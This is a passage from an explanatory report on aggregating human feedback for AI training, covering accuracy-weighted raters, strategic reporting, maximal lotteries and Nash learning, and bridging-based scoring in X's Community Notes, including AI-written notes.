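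Hao and Duan set the step size α to ⅔ × √(2 ln N / T), which increases with the number of raters N and decreases with the number of rounds T. They prove that the regret is then at most 3√(T ln N / 2), which is of order √T.

Because of its constants, this guarantee falls below 0.1 per round only after about 2,070 rounds with 100 raters. That would take 40 years with weekly updates, or 14 months with updates every five hours, the pace Cursor reported. The mechanism may do better than its guarantee, but the guarantee gives a six-week project no useful assurance.

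Hao and Duan also prove that two simpler rules can have regret proportional to T. Their example for the plain average has one rater who is always right and others so badly wrong that the average has a squared error of at least one half in every round. The plain average never gives the good rater more weight than the others. This example is extreme, because nearly everyone on the panel is confidently wrong about nearly everything.

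Hao and Duan's argument against the median depends on what raters want. A rule is strategyproof if no rater gains by misreporting, and the median is strategyproof when raters care how close the result is to their own view. In Hao and Duan's model, raters want weight, and under the median rule only a rater who reports the median gets any. Each rater therefore tries to match the others' reports. They can all report 0.3, for example, even if none of them believes it.

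### Why honest reports maximise a rater's weight

Hao and Duan's mechanism is truthful in the sense that a rater who wants as much weight as possible should report honestly. Suppose a rater believes that customers will prefer the first answer with probability b, and reports r. The squared error they expect is

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = (r − b)² + b(1 − b)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when r = b. Any other report lowers the rater's expected weight in the next round and in all later rounds, because each weight is a multiple of the one before. A rater with b = 0.9 expects a squared error of 0.09 from an honest report and 0.10 from an exaggerated report of 1.

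Roughgarden and Schrijvers had already proved this for squared error in 2017. They also showed that if the penalty is instead the absolute difference between report and outcome, forecasters do best by rounding their probability to 0 or 1. Someone who thinks an event has a 49% chance would report 0.

The proof has a gap because it assumes that raters care only about their own weight. A rater's influence on the model depends on their share of the total weight, since the second stage divides by that total. Freeman and colleagues show that honest reporting is no longer optimal when raters care about this share. Suppose one rater believes the outcome has a 50% chance of being 1, while all the others report 0. If the outcome is 1, the others lose weight, so each unit of the first rater's weight is a larger share of the total. That rater therefore benefits from reporting slightly above 0.5, which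 gives them slightly more weight if the outcome is 1 and slightly less if it is 0. With three raters and α = 0.1, the best report is about 0.508.

This lie is tiny, and there is reason to expect such lies to stay small. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) cites a proof that, under a standard method of this family, any report that differs from the truth by more than order 1/√T is a losing strategy.

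Exact honesty is possible too. Freeman and colleagues compare each rater's loss with the weighted average loss:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss))

where η is again a step size. The shares always add up to 1, so nobody has to divide by a total, and honest reporting maximises a rater's expected share in the next round. Their regret bound is still of order √(T ln N).

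*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) uses a lottery to solve the open problem of keeping raters honest when they plan further ahead. For each past round, the mechanism draws one rater at random and gives that rater a penalty point with a probability that rises with their loss. It then follows the rater with the fewest points. Honest reporting is the best strategy for a rater who wants to be selected in any future round, provided they regard the rounds as independent. The regret grows with √N instead of √(ln N), which makes it about five times as large for 100 raters, ignoring constants and a factor of log T.

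None of these proofs covers a rater who cares about what the model does. Under Hao and Duan's rule, a member of group 2 who reports 0 instead of 0.1 immediately pulls the average further towards y. By that rater's own beliefs, the exaggeration raises the expected squared error from 0.09 to 0.10, which makes them lose about 0.1% of their weight per round. Many people would accept that loss. Hao and Duan introduce their raters as people who want to pull the model towards their own preferences, but in the proof those raters maximise total weight.

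### The simulation

Hao and Duan tested the mechanism on summarising Reddit posts, using real posts but randomly generated rater preferences and ground truth. With five simulated raters, over 100 rounds, the weights came to reflect each rater's accuracy. With 100 simulated raters, the mechanism's average regret per round fell towards zero, while regret stayed above zero for averaging the raters' feedback or taking its median.

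Hao and Duan don't explain how some of these raters came to be more accurate than others. If every preference were an independent random number between 0 and 1, and every outcome a coin flip, each rater would have an expected squared error of 0.33. The average of 100 such raters would nearly always be close to 0.5 and would have an error of about 0.25, so over many rounds the plain average would beat the best rater. Hao and Duan found that the best rater beat the plain average, so their procedure must have made some raters' preferences track the outcomes. The simulation can't show how real raters would behave, or whether real customers supply a ground truth worth tracking.

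### What happens to x and y

The running example shows what the mechanism does when nobody is mistaken. Suppose that group 1 reports 0.9 for x over y in every round and group 2 reports 0.1. Customers are divided in the same way as the raters, so x wins 55% of the time. The expected squared errors are

group 1: 0.55 × 0.01 + 0.45 × 0.81 = 0.37

group 2: 0.55 × 0.81 + 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.45

With α = 0.1 and enough comparisons per round to average out chance, a member of group 1 keeps 96.3% of their weight each round and a member of group 2 keeps 95.5%, a difference that compounds over successive rounds.

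| Rounds | Weight of a group 1 rater relative to a group 2 rater | Combined report for x | Expected squared error of the combined report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.248 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.267 |
| 500 | 65 | 0.89 | 0.363 |

After 500 rounds, group 2 makes up 45% of the raters but has about 1% of the weight. The developer now trains the model as if x won 89% of comparisons. x's Bradley–Terry lead over y has grown from 0.16 to 2.1, although customers are as divided as before. A 51 to 49 majority would also gain nearly all the weight, but about five times more slowly.

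The combined report also gets worse as a forecast, starting close to the true figure of 55% and moving away from it. This is consistent with the regret guarantee, which only limits how much worse the mechanism can do than the best single rater. Here that rater has an error of 0.37, while a constant report of 0.5 would have an error of 0.25. The plain average, which Hao and Duan criticise for its regret, beats the best rater in every round. When raters hold opposing values, each of them is a poor forecaster of a divided public, so a mechanism can match the best of them and still forecast poorly.

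The deeper problem is that the truthfulness proof treats a rater's preference as a forecast. It assumes that a rater who prefers y with a strength of 0.9 also believes there is a 90% chance that customers will prefer y. That may be reasonable when the question is which answer gets a date right, but not when a rater likes long, qualified answers and knows that most people don't. If members of group 2 know that x wins 55% of the time, they maximise their weight by reporting 0.55, which has an expected error of 0.2475. If everyone does this, the developer gets an accurate forecast of the majority's taste but learns nothing about what the raters themselves want.

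The mechanism also needs a customer verdict on every pair the raters judged. A developer with all those verdicts could train on them directly, so raters are useful mainly because they can judge answers before release and because their weights from past pairs help with new ones.

### Many sources with a limited amount of bias

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, do not use outcomes. They assume that an ideal judge exists but that the developer never sees its judgments. In each of K rounds, M sources, which may be annotators, experts or other AI models, compare the model's output with that of a fixed reference model. Each source prefers the model's output with some probability, which can differ from the ideal judge's. Shi and colleagues assume that the sizes of these differences, added up over all rounds, come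 to at most ω for any one source, and they call ω the source's deviation budget.

Regret here measures how far the model falls short of the best possible policy in how often the ideal judge would prefer its output to the reference. If the learner already knows how its actions affect its surroundings, the regret of their algorithm is of order √(K/M) + ω, ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the reward model. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better order than the larger of √(K/M) and ω, so the two bounds depend on K, M and ω in the same way. If the learner has to discover how its surroundings respond, the regret has a further term of order √K that adding sources doesn't reduce. Writing a single answer fits the first case, since the model produces every word itself. A long conversation is closer to the second, because the user's replies are unpredictable.

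The first part of the bound is chance error, which averages out as M rises, and the second is bias, which does not. For example, one of two answers might be better by a margin of ω/K in every round while all the sources choose between them at random. Their total deviation stays within the budget, but their votes contain no information about which answer is better. Any algorithm will therefore pick the worse answer about half the time and lose about ω/2 in total.

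If K = 10,000 and ω = 20, and we ignore constants, the chance error with one source is 100, so extra sources help a lot. With 25 sources it falls to 20, the same size as the bias. With 100 sources it falls to 10, but the bias is still 20. Beyond roughly 25 sources, the developer would gain more from better raters or clearer instructions than from more raters.

Ignoring bias can do much more harm. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which an algorithm that pools all labels without weights, and allows only for chance error, has a regret of order ω√K. With the same numbers, that is 2,000 instead of about 30. The algorithm deliberately tries answers that might be good, and biased labels can mislead it for many rounds. The example is a worst case for that kind of algorithm, so it is weak evidence of how much harm pooling does in an ordinary RLHF project.

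Their remedy is to weight comparisons, whereas Hao and Duan weight raters. When reward models that are still plausible differ widely on a past comparison, that comparison strongly influences the fit, and a biased label would do the most damage there. The algorithm gives such comparisons less weight, so it doesn't need to determine which raters are good. However, the developer must supply an upper limit for ω, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true deviation is larger.

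The budget also limits which disagreements the theory can handle. Suppose the ideal judge prefers x to y with probability 0.55 and a member of group 2 with probability 0.1. The deviation is 0.45 in every round, or 4,500 over 10,000 rounds. When ω grows in proportion to K like this, no algorithm can guarantee that regret per round will shrink. So the theory suits biases that are small or become rare, such as those of a rater who misreads the guidelines at first and then learns them. It doesn't cover lasting differences in what people want, which Shi and colleagues leave to future work.

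### Checkable facts and contested values

Weighting raters by accuracy is right for questions whose answers don't depend on opinion, such as whether a web address works, a program passes its tests or a recipe gives a safe cooking time for chicken. On these questions, a careful minority should be able to overrule a careless majority. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work, and weighting by accuracy would have helped.

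When the outcome is a preference, as in Hao and Duan's third stage, "accuracy" means similarity to the typical customer. A rater with unusual needs will score badly however careful they are, and so would a mental health specialist with a minority clinical philosophy.

A single weight per rater makes this worse, because it carries over between subjects. If most of the comparisons are about style, a member of group 2 who is excellent at spotting false claims loses influence over facts as well as style. A developer could avoid this by weighting raters by accuracy only on questions with a checkable answer, and counting them equally on everything else after removing those who fail basic attention checks. That requires someone to sort the questions, and many involve both facts and preferences. For example, whether a medical answer is too cautious depends on the size of the risk and on how much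 risk a person is willing to take.

Raters' past judgments can be useful even where no right answer exists. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, note that crowdsourcing methods typically assume a true label. Their own goal is to predict the distribution of opinion in a whole population from a few raters. They asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, on an 11-point scale, and used the answers of up to 20 of them to predict the distribution of answers among the other 19.

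They compared a simple average, adjusted towards a prior guess, with a model that had learned from earlier questions how individual answers relate to the overall spread. The learned model matched the simple method with about 44% fewer raters when they reduced the answers to five points, and with about 54% fewer on the full 11-point scale. It had almost no advantage with yes-or-no answers, which suggests that developers who collect only binary comparisons would gain little from it. The population was 19 people and the questions were not about AI outputs, so the savings may not carry over to RLHF. But predicting the spread of answers is a better goal for contested questions, because a forecast of 55% for x and 45% for y counts as a success, while a method that reports near-certainty for x would score badly.

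## A continuing vote among raters who come and go

Voting rules usually assume a fixed electorate, a fixed list of options and a single count, none of which a feedback stream has. Brandl and Brandt (2024), in *A natural adaptive process for collective decision-making*, propose a vote that never closes, so voters can arrive, leave or change their minds.

### The urn process

The process uses an urn of N balls, each carrying the name of one answer. In each round, a randomly chosen rater draws two balls, picks the answer they prefer, relabels the other ball with that answer's name, and puts both balls back. If the two balls carry the same name, nothing changes. With a small probability r, called the mutation rate, the round instead consists of drawing one ball and relabelling it with a randomly chosen answer.

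Answers that win comparisons spread through the urn, and answers that lose die out. Mutation keeps every answer possible. Without it, one answer would eventually be on every ball, and no later rater could bring the others back. A developer could use the urn as a policy, giving each answer with a probability equal to its share of the balls.

### Maximal lotteries

The urn approximates a maximal lottery, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. Let m(a, b) be the share of raters who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a. In the running example, m(x, y) and m(x, z) are both 0.1, and m(y, z) is 1. A lottery p, which gives each answer a a probability p(a), is maximal if for every answer b

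sum over all a of p(a) × m(a, b) ≥ 0

No rival answer or random mixture of rivals beats the lottery on average in majority comparisons. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one such lottery exists.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1. The hard case is a majority cycle. Suppose 40% of raters rank three answers x, y, z, another 35% rank them y, z, x, and the other 25% rank them z, x, y. Then x beats y by 65 to 35, y beats z by 75 to 25, and z beats x by 60 to 40. Whichever answer the developer chooses, a majority would prefer a different one. The maximal lottery gives x 50%, y 20% and z 30%. These figures don't match the sizes of the groups, because in a three-way cycle each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Answer x gets the highest probability because y beats z by the widest margin.

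Cycles may be uncommon. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites evidence that most real political elections have a Condorcet winner, in which case the lottery picks that winner with certainty. It is an open question whether the same is true of votes on AI answers.

### What the convergence theorem requires

Brandl and Brandt prove that the urn stays close to a maximal lottery in all but a small fraction of rounds, whatever its initial contents. To make both the distance and the fraction as small as desired, the developer has to choose a low enough mutation rate first and then an urn large enough for that rate. The chance that the urn is still far from a maximal lottery because of its initial contents shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

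The order of those two choices matters. If mutations are too rare for the size of the urn, a single answer takes over all the balls until a mutation happens to let another answer replace it. If mutations are too frequent, they push the answers towards equal shares. In the running example with a large urn, x settles at about 97% when r is 1%, but at only 71% when r is 10%.

Brandl and Brandt simulated an electorate of 900 voters with a Condorcet winner that two-thirds of them preferred to each other alternative. They used 50 balls and a mutation rate of 2%. From round 177 on, the winner held at least 90% of the balls in all but three rounds, and by then the process had consulted only 160 voters. They also simulated a symmetrical three-way cycle with 5,000 balls over 500,000 rounds. Although every ball started with the same name, the three alternatives' shares of the urn became nearly equal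 and stayed that way most of the time.

They also give a formula for the size of the urn when the electorate has a Condorcet winner. In the 900-voter example, 70 balls and a mutation rate of 1 in 60 are enough to keep the winner on 90% of the balls in at least 90% of rounds. For the 55% majority of the running example, the formula gives 300 balls and a mutation rate of 1 in 200.

### Why y leads before x wins

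The theorem describes the long run, and the running example behaves quite differently at first. Leaving mutation aside, the expected change in an answer's share in one round is

(2/N) × its current share × its average margin against a randomly drawn ball

Suppose the three answers start with equal shares. The average margin of x is (0.1 + 0.1)/3, or 0.067, so its share grows by 0.044/N per round. The average margin of y is (1 − 0.1)/3, or 0.3, so its share grows by 0.2/N, more than four times as fast. Answer y grows at the expense of z, which it always beats. Once z is nearly gone, y is mostly compared with x and loses to it 55 to 45.

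The table follows these expected changes in an urn of 300 balls.

| Rounds | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 300 | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| 600 | 43% | 53% | 4% |
| 1,500 | 58% | 42% | under 1% |
| 4,500 | 91% | 9% | under 1% |

Answer y stays ahead for about 1,000 rounds, and x takes about 4,300 rounds to reach 90%. Chance would move a real urn several percentage points off this path.

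Answer y leads early because, at equal shares, the answer with the highest average margin also has the highest Borda score. The process therefore starts by favouring the same answer as pooling does. If nobody ever relabelled a ball, the winners would keep following the Borda scores. In rounds with two different answers, y would win 48% of the time, x 37% and z 15%.

A stream that keeps changing may therefore never reach the limit in the theorem. If the developer replaces the answers every 600 rounds and resets their shares to equal, answers like y will be ahead at the end of every period, even though the rule is supposed to select answers like x. Anyone who adopts the urn for its long-run properties should first check that the raters and answers will stay the same for long enough.

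### How well the advantages hold up

Brandl and Brandt point out that each voter has little to do in the urn process and never has to rank all the options. The number of rounds doesn't depend on the number of voters, so 9 million voters could produce exactly the same path as 900. It does depend on the size of the majority, and x takes 3.3 times as many rounds to spread with a 55% majority as with a two-thirds majority. In more than half of the 4,300 rounds in the running example, both balls carry the same name, so no voter has to compare anything. That still leaves about 1,800 comparisons for one question with three possible answers, far more than developers normally collect for a single prompt.

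A rater who cares only about the current round's winner should vote for the answer they prefer, since nothing else affects the outcome. But a rater who cares about later rounds can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly, as Brandl and Brandt acknowledge. In the cycle above, 35% of raters rank y first and x last. If some of them vote for z whenever y and z come up, they shrink y's margin over z, and the probability of x depends on that margin. In the long run x becomes less likely and both y and z become more likely, even though these raters voted against y. If the whole group does this, z beats both other answers and wins outright, which they may well prefer to a 50% chance of x. This weakness is hard to avoid, because Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that among randomised rules that never choose an answer everybody likes less than some other, only following a randomly selected voter is strategyproof.

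The next round also depends only on what is in the urn now, but the urn's contents reflect earlier votes. Suppose x has settled at about 98% in the 300-ball urn, and then the groups swap sizes, so that 55% of raters want y. Roughly 5,000 more rounds pass before y overtakes x. Brandl and Brandt claim only that the urn keeps up when a small fraction of voters change between rounds. A smaller urn reacts faster but fluctuates more, much as a larger step size does in an Elo-style update.

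Exact duplicates do not affect a maximal lottery. If the model can write z in ten ways, x still wins in the end, whereas under the Borda count the extra copies help y. But the duplicates do delay x's win. With twelve equally common names in the urn, x starts at 8% and y climbs to about 83% before x catches up, which takes about 3,600 rounds instead of 1,000. Near-duplicates are a more serious problem because, as Halpern and colleagues note, adding one can change the lottery itself, however similar it is to the original. Language models also produce paraphrases far more often than exact copies.

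### Answers that depend on context

A separate urn for every prompt and every kind of user would need far too many votes. *Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) replaces the urns with one neural network. The network takes in what the system knows about a user and returns a number of balls for each answer. The system draws two answers in proportion to those numbers and asks the user to choose. It then adds one ball to the winner's number, takes one from the loser's, and adjusts the network so that its output moves slightly towards the new numbers. Because similar users share the same network, a vote by one of them also changes what the others see.

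When preferences form a cycle, the network's output can keep oscillating, although its average over time converges. Heymann addresses this by training a second network to reproduce the first network's outputs across the whole run, which averages out the oscillations.

Heymann tested the method on artificial users, represented as points on a plane, who always preferred the nearest answer. The system received only the grid square each user was in. The trained network had a win rate of 0.50 against maximal lotteries calculated exactly for each square, and it won between 62% and 78% of comparisons against Borda winners.

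The first result is weaker than it looks. Nothing can beat a maximal lottery on average, so 0.50 is the best possible score against it, but in a cycle any answer that the lottery uses also scores exactly 0.50. A network that always gave x in the cycle above would pass this test. In the second result, part of the advantage over Borda may have come from using more information about the user, because Heymann describes only the lottery as adapted to context.

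A later test in *Adaptive Preference Aggregation for Recommender Systems* (2025) is more convincing. Heymann compared the network's actual probabilities with the theoretical ones for two groups of users. In one group, a reward model would go against the majority's preferences. The network recovered the right lottery for both groups. All of these experiments used a short, fixed list of answers, and Heymann leaves testing at scale to future work.

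### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, a method with the same target for models that write free text. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how likely a rater is to prefer the first. Unlike a set of Bradley–Terry scores, a preference model can represent the running example exactly. The developer then trains the policy by self-play. The policy writes an answer, a version of the same policy writes a rival answer, and the reward is the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first answer.

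Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time. For a single prompt with a finite list of answers and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves the connection and reports controlled experiments in which the method followed the majority where standard RLHF did not.

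In self-play, the rival changes along with the policy, so the running example takes a similar course to the urn. While z is common, y earns the highest reward. As the policy learns to avoid z, y gets fewer easy wins, and x becomes the best reply.

In practice, developers keep the KL penalty, which can stop this process before it finishes. The equilibrium follows the standard RLHF formula, with an answer's chance of beating the policy's own output in place of its reward score. If the three answers start equally likely and β, the strength of optimisation, is 2, the model gives y 41% of the time, x 37% and z 22%. At β = 10 it gives x 55%, y 41% and z 4%, and at β = 100 it gives x 99%. The Condorcet winner, x, becomes the most common answer only when β exceeds about 5.5.

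The method's strongest theoretical support comes from Gölz and colleagues, who show that maximal lotteries achieve the lowest distortion possible from one comparison per rater. Halpern and colleagues explain that this guarantee still holds under the KL penalty, provided the benchmark is the best policy that stays equally close to the starting model. Pooling has no such guarantee under the KL penalty.

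Developers can also spread the training across many participants. *EGGROLL-IPO* (2026) describes a system where participants contribute computing power, prompts and preferences to one shared model, with an objective that targets the maximal lottery. This objective outperformed a simpler one in three controlled experiments. Participants can also train separate models while observing one another. For this case, Vojnović (2026) proves in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* that the group, averaged over rounds, approximates a maximal lottery if each participant stays close to the others' current models and compares its answers with theirs. But this lottery weights participants by how much attention they receive, so well-connected participants have more influence.

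### The 55% take everything

The main objection to maximal lotteries is that they can ignore minorities. In the running example, the lottery always picks x, the last choice of 45% of raters. The rule randomises to resolve cycles and ties, not to give minorities a share of the decisions. If raters split exactly evenly between two answers, any mixture of them is maximal, but at 51 to 49 the lottery always picks the larger side's answer.

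The rule also ignores how strongly people feel. In Vojnović's example, one participant strongly prefers one response and two others mildly prefer another. A rule that adds up rewards picks the first response, but a rule based on comparisons picks the second, because even the strongest preference counts for no more than a 100% chance of winning a comparison.

Defenders of the lottery can reply that every alternative overrules somebody. A developer who gives y goes against the 55% who prefer x, and the comparisons don't show whether y has the higher average value. When a developer has only anonymous comparisons, the distortion result is a reason to prefer the lottery, but only as protection against the worst case. If the developer has evidence that y is a tolerable second choice for group 1, the case for y is stronger.

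If the system can tell the groups apart from context, it can partly solve this problem by calculating a separate lottery for each, giving x to group 1 and y to group 2. A stronger KL penalty would also leave the minority with some share, but its size would depend on the penalty and the starting model instead of the votes.

None of this helps when one answer has to serve everyone. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* recommends maximal lotteries for frequently repeated decisions, where the luck of each draw averages out, and Brandl and Brandt suggest them for low-stakes choices such as music for a radio station. Repetition evens out luck when majority preferences form a cycle, but it doesn't help a permanent minority. The same 45% can be outvoted on every question, which is the problem that proportional rules try to solve.

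## Rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree

Under majority rule, the same 45% of raters can lose every vote. Bridging is meant to avoid this by taking into account who approves of an answer, as well as how many people do. It gives credit for approval shared by people who usually disagree.

Raters approve or disapprove of each answer separately. Suppose each rater in the running example approves of their top two answers. Then everyone approves of y, 55% approve of x and 45% approve of z. x wins under majority comparisons, but y wins under bridging because it is the only answer with support in both groups.

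Average approval also picks y here, but the two standards can pick different answers. Suppose 80 raters belong to one camp and 20 to another. An answer that only the larger camp likes has 80% approval, while one liked by 70% of each camp has 70%. Bridging picks the second answer even though its average approval is lower.

Bridging also differs from compromise, which falls between two positions and may please neither side. For example, an answer that points out that a photograph is ten years old can satisfy both sides without taking a position between them.

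Like the Borda count, bridging tends to favour broadly acceptable answers, but it may find none. In the running example, no answer has support in both groups if each rater approves only of their first choice.

### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X promises to show a note publicly if enough contributors with different points of view find it helpful.

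The system infers those points of view from past ratings. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core formula:

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the general level of ratings and i(rater) is how lenient the rater is. The two f terms are viewpoint factors. Their product raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The term i(note) measures how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. X shows the note if this term passes a threshold.

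Fitting the model means finding the values that minimise the total squared error plus a penalty on large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that the penalty is five times heavier on the general, rater and note terms (0.15 times the square) than on the viewpoint factors (0.03 times the square). The fit therefore attributes support to a shared viewpoint wherever possible.

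Suppose the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1, μ is 0.2, no rater is unusually lenient or strict, and the threshold is 0.4. Each note gets 80 ratings from the larger camp and 20 from the smaller.

| | Helpful ratings, larger camp | Helpful ratings, smaller camp | Average rating | Note's own term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.30 | not shown |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.50 | shown |

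With these viewpoints, the note's own term is close to the midpoint between the two camps' average ratings, minus μ. For note A, that is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The sizes of the camps do not affect this calculation. In the running example, y would get 0.8, and x and z would both get 0.3 even though x has more supporters than z.

A high midpoint does not guarantee that both camps approve. A note that all of one camp but only 30% of the other find helpful would get 0.45 and pass. X therefore applies further checks, which *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) describes. They include a minimum level of net helpful ratings and a requirement that the note's viewpoint factor be between −0.5 and 0.5. The example note has a factor of 0.35, so it would still meet the viewpoint requirement.

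### How a note's status changes

X recalculates the scores as ratings arrive. Suppose a new note has ten helpful ratings, all from the camp with viewpoint +1. These ratings could mean that the note is good or only that it suits that camp. Because the model penalises viewpoint factors less than the note's own term, it attributes five-sixths of the support to viewpoint, and the note's own term is only 0.13. One rating from the other camp raises that term to 0.77 if it is "helpful", but only to 0.29 if it is "not helpful".

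Real raters' viewpoints are less extreme and less certain, and X requires more evidence than this. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note effectively needs about 10 ratings before X shows it and about 5 before X marks it as not helpful. X normally locks a note's status two weeks after a contributor submits it. Until then, a note can appear and then disappear.

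Chuai and colleagues studied 437,396 Community Notes on X and 35 million ratings of them from late 2022 to mid-2024. X showed 10.0% of the notes, and 30.2% of those later lost their status. The number of ratings rose by 39% as soon as a note appeared. Raters who usually agreed with the note's author became more favourable, while those who usually disagreed became less so.

Chuai and colleagues also re-ran the algorithm without the later ratings from the note author's usual opponents, and the estimated helpfulness of the notes that had disappeared went up. They conclude that polarised rating explains the disappearances better than poor quality does. The re-run is weak evidence for this, because removing the people most likely to object would tend to raise a note's score whether or not their objections were fair. Some of these notes may have passed at first because a few early ratings were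 unrepresentative.

### More than one kind of disagreement

The algorithm places everyone on a single viewpoint axis. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one axis is enough by refitting the basic model to 212.9 million ratings. They then compared versions with different numbers of axes on a later dataset by predicting ratings they had held back. The typical error was 0.377 with no axes and 0.309 with one. A second axis clearly helped, lowering the error to 0.290, but a third lowered it only to 0.289.

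They interpret the first axis as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news. In a further test, they estimated raters' positions without using notes on COVID or Ukraine. Those positions still predicted how the same raters judged notes on both subjects, so the second axis reflects something about the raters and not just the topic. The label "trust in institutions" is less certain, because the second axis from this test had an equally weak match with both original axes.

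The second kind of disagreement strongly affects which notes appear. Among notes that have at least 100 ratings and barely divide left from right, X shows 71.5% of those least divisive on the second axis, but only 11.7% of the most divisive. Adding a second axis to the model would not by itself get the most divisive notes shown, since their own term is low in both versions. X would have to decide whether a note must bridge both divides, which would be stricter than the present rule, or only one of them, which would be more permissive.

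### Agreement and accuracy

There is some evidence that the notes people agree on are accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. But we can't infer much from that study about notes on other subjects, or about how many accurate notes never appeared.

The share of notes that X shows varies greatly by subject. Andreou and Sirivianos put it at 27.2% for scams, 9.0% for COVID and vaccines, and 6.7% for immigration. This is probably because both camps dislike fraud but disagree about what counts as misleading on immigration. Notes on immigration are unlikely to be four times less accurate than notes on scams, so the fact that a note isn't shown is poor evidence that it is wrong. A note that is shown can also be wrong, because both camps can make the same mistake.

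The rule selects notes, but it may also influence raters. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, found that the estimated positions of 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors became less polarised after bridging replaced majority voting. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes on the platform could have contributed. The positions are also the algorithm's own estimates.

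### Few notes, often late

Fortune (2025) reported in July on a study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, which found that more than 90% of notes on X were never published. For those that were, the average wait had fallen from over 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. The institute considered even 14 days far too slow, since misinformation spreads within hours. In the June 2026 data of Andreou and Sirivianos, X had shown 10.85% of the notes that had at least five ratings.

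Defenders can reply that a strict rule should reject many proposals, and that one good note per post is enough. Counting posts instead of notes improves the figure only slightly. In Chuai and colleagues' data, X showed a note at some point on about 15% of the posts that had one proposed.

Many notes also fail because too few people rate them. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than 10 ratings. This affects small language communities most. X shows 7.8% of Greek notes, but Andreou and Sirivianos estimate that it would show 11.7% if Greek notes received as many ratings as notes in general.

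One remedy is to learn more from each rating. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the model gives all raters equal influence on a note's estimated quality once it has accounted for viewpoint. They propose estimating each rater's quality too. In November 2025, X also responded to complaints about speed by announcing a pilot of a new way to combine note scores, according to a public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

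Delay matters more for some uses than for others. A correction does little good if it arrives after a post has stopped spreading, but the ratings of that correction can still help to train a model months later.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let developers connect AI systems that propose notes, while people still do all the rating. The Columbia Journalism Review found in an early count that eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes visible each day. By June 2026, a single system, the Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed. Miller and colleagues, who built it, report that its notes received only 22% of all ratings. The number of notes shown per day, from people and AI together, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

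The Community Writer reduces the number of ratings it needs partly by deleting unpromising notes early. A model uses the first few ratings, grouped by the raters' viewpoints, to predict whether a note will succeed. If the predicted chance is low enough, the system deletes the note, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers some work, but it also means that the system sometimes rejects a note based on a prediction of their verdict rather than their actual verdict.

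X also lets AI writers submit more notes if their earlier ones did well. It calculates a hit rate by subtracting the number of notes that raters reject from the number that X shows, then dividing by the total number of notes. A writer with a 10% hit rate can submit up to 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit up to 500. This discourages spam, but it also gives developers a reason to target posts about scams rather than immigration, because raters who usually disagree are more likely to agree about scams.

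In May 2026 the news site Indicator objected that power over Community Notes was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Keith Coleman, a vice-president at X, replied that people clearly value the AI notes. The ratings support Coleman's claim that people value the notes, but they don't show whether people are happy with the choice of subjects. People still contribute a good deal, since 30% of posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal.

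In an independent trial, Li and Bakker (2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. On the 0-to-1 scale, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones.

X nevertheless showed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human notes, 13% against 18%. The AI notes tended to arrive later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker used only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores than the human notes. Raters complained more often that an AI note was unnecessary, in many cases because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

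### Training a model on the community's ratings

Li and colleagues (2025) go further and propose training note-writing models on the ratings, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would first predict how different types of user would rate a draft. The system would then calculate the draft's expected own term, i(note), from those predictions and use it as the reward. In the earlier example, this method would score note B above note A, whereas a pooled reward model could do the reverse. The method works only if the developer records which rater gave each rating.

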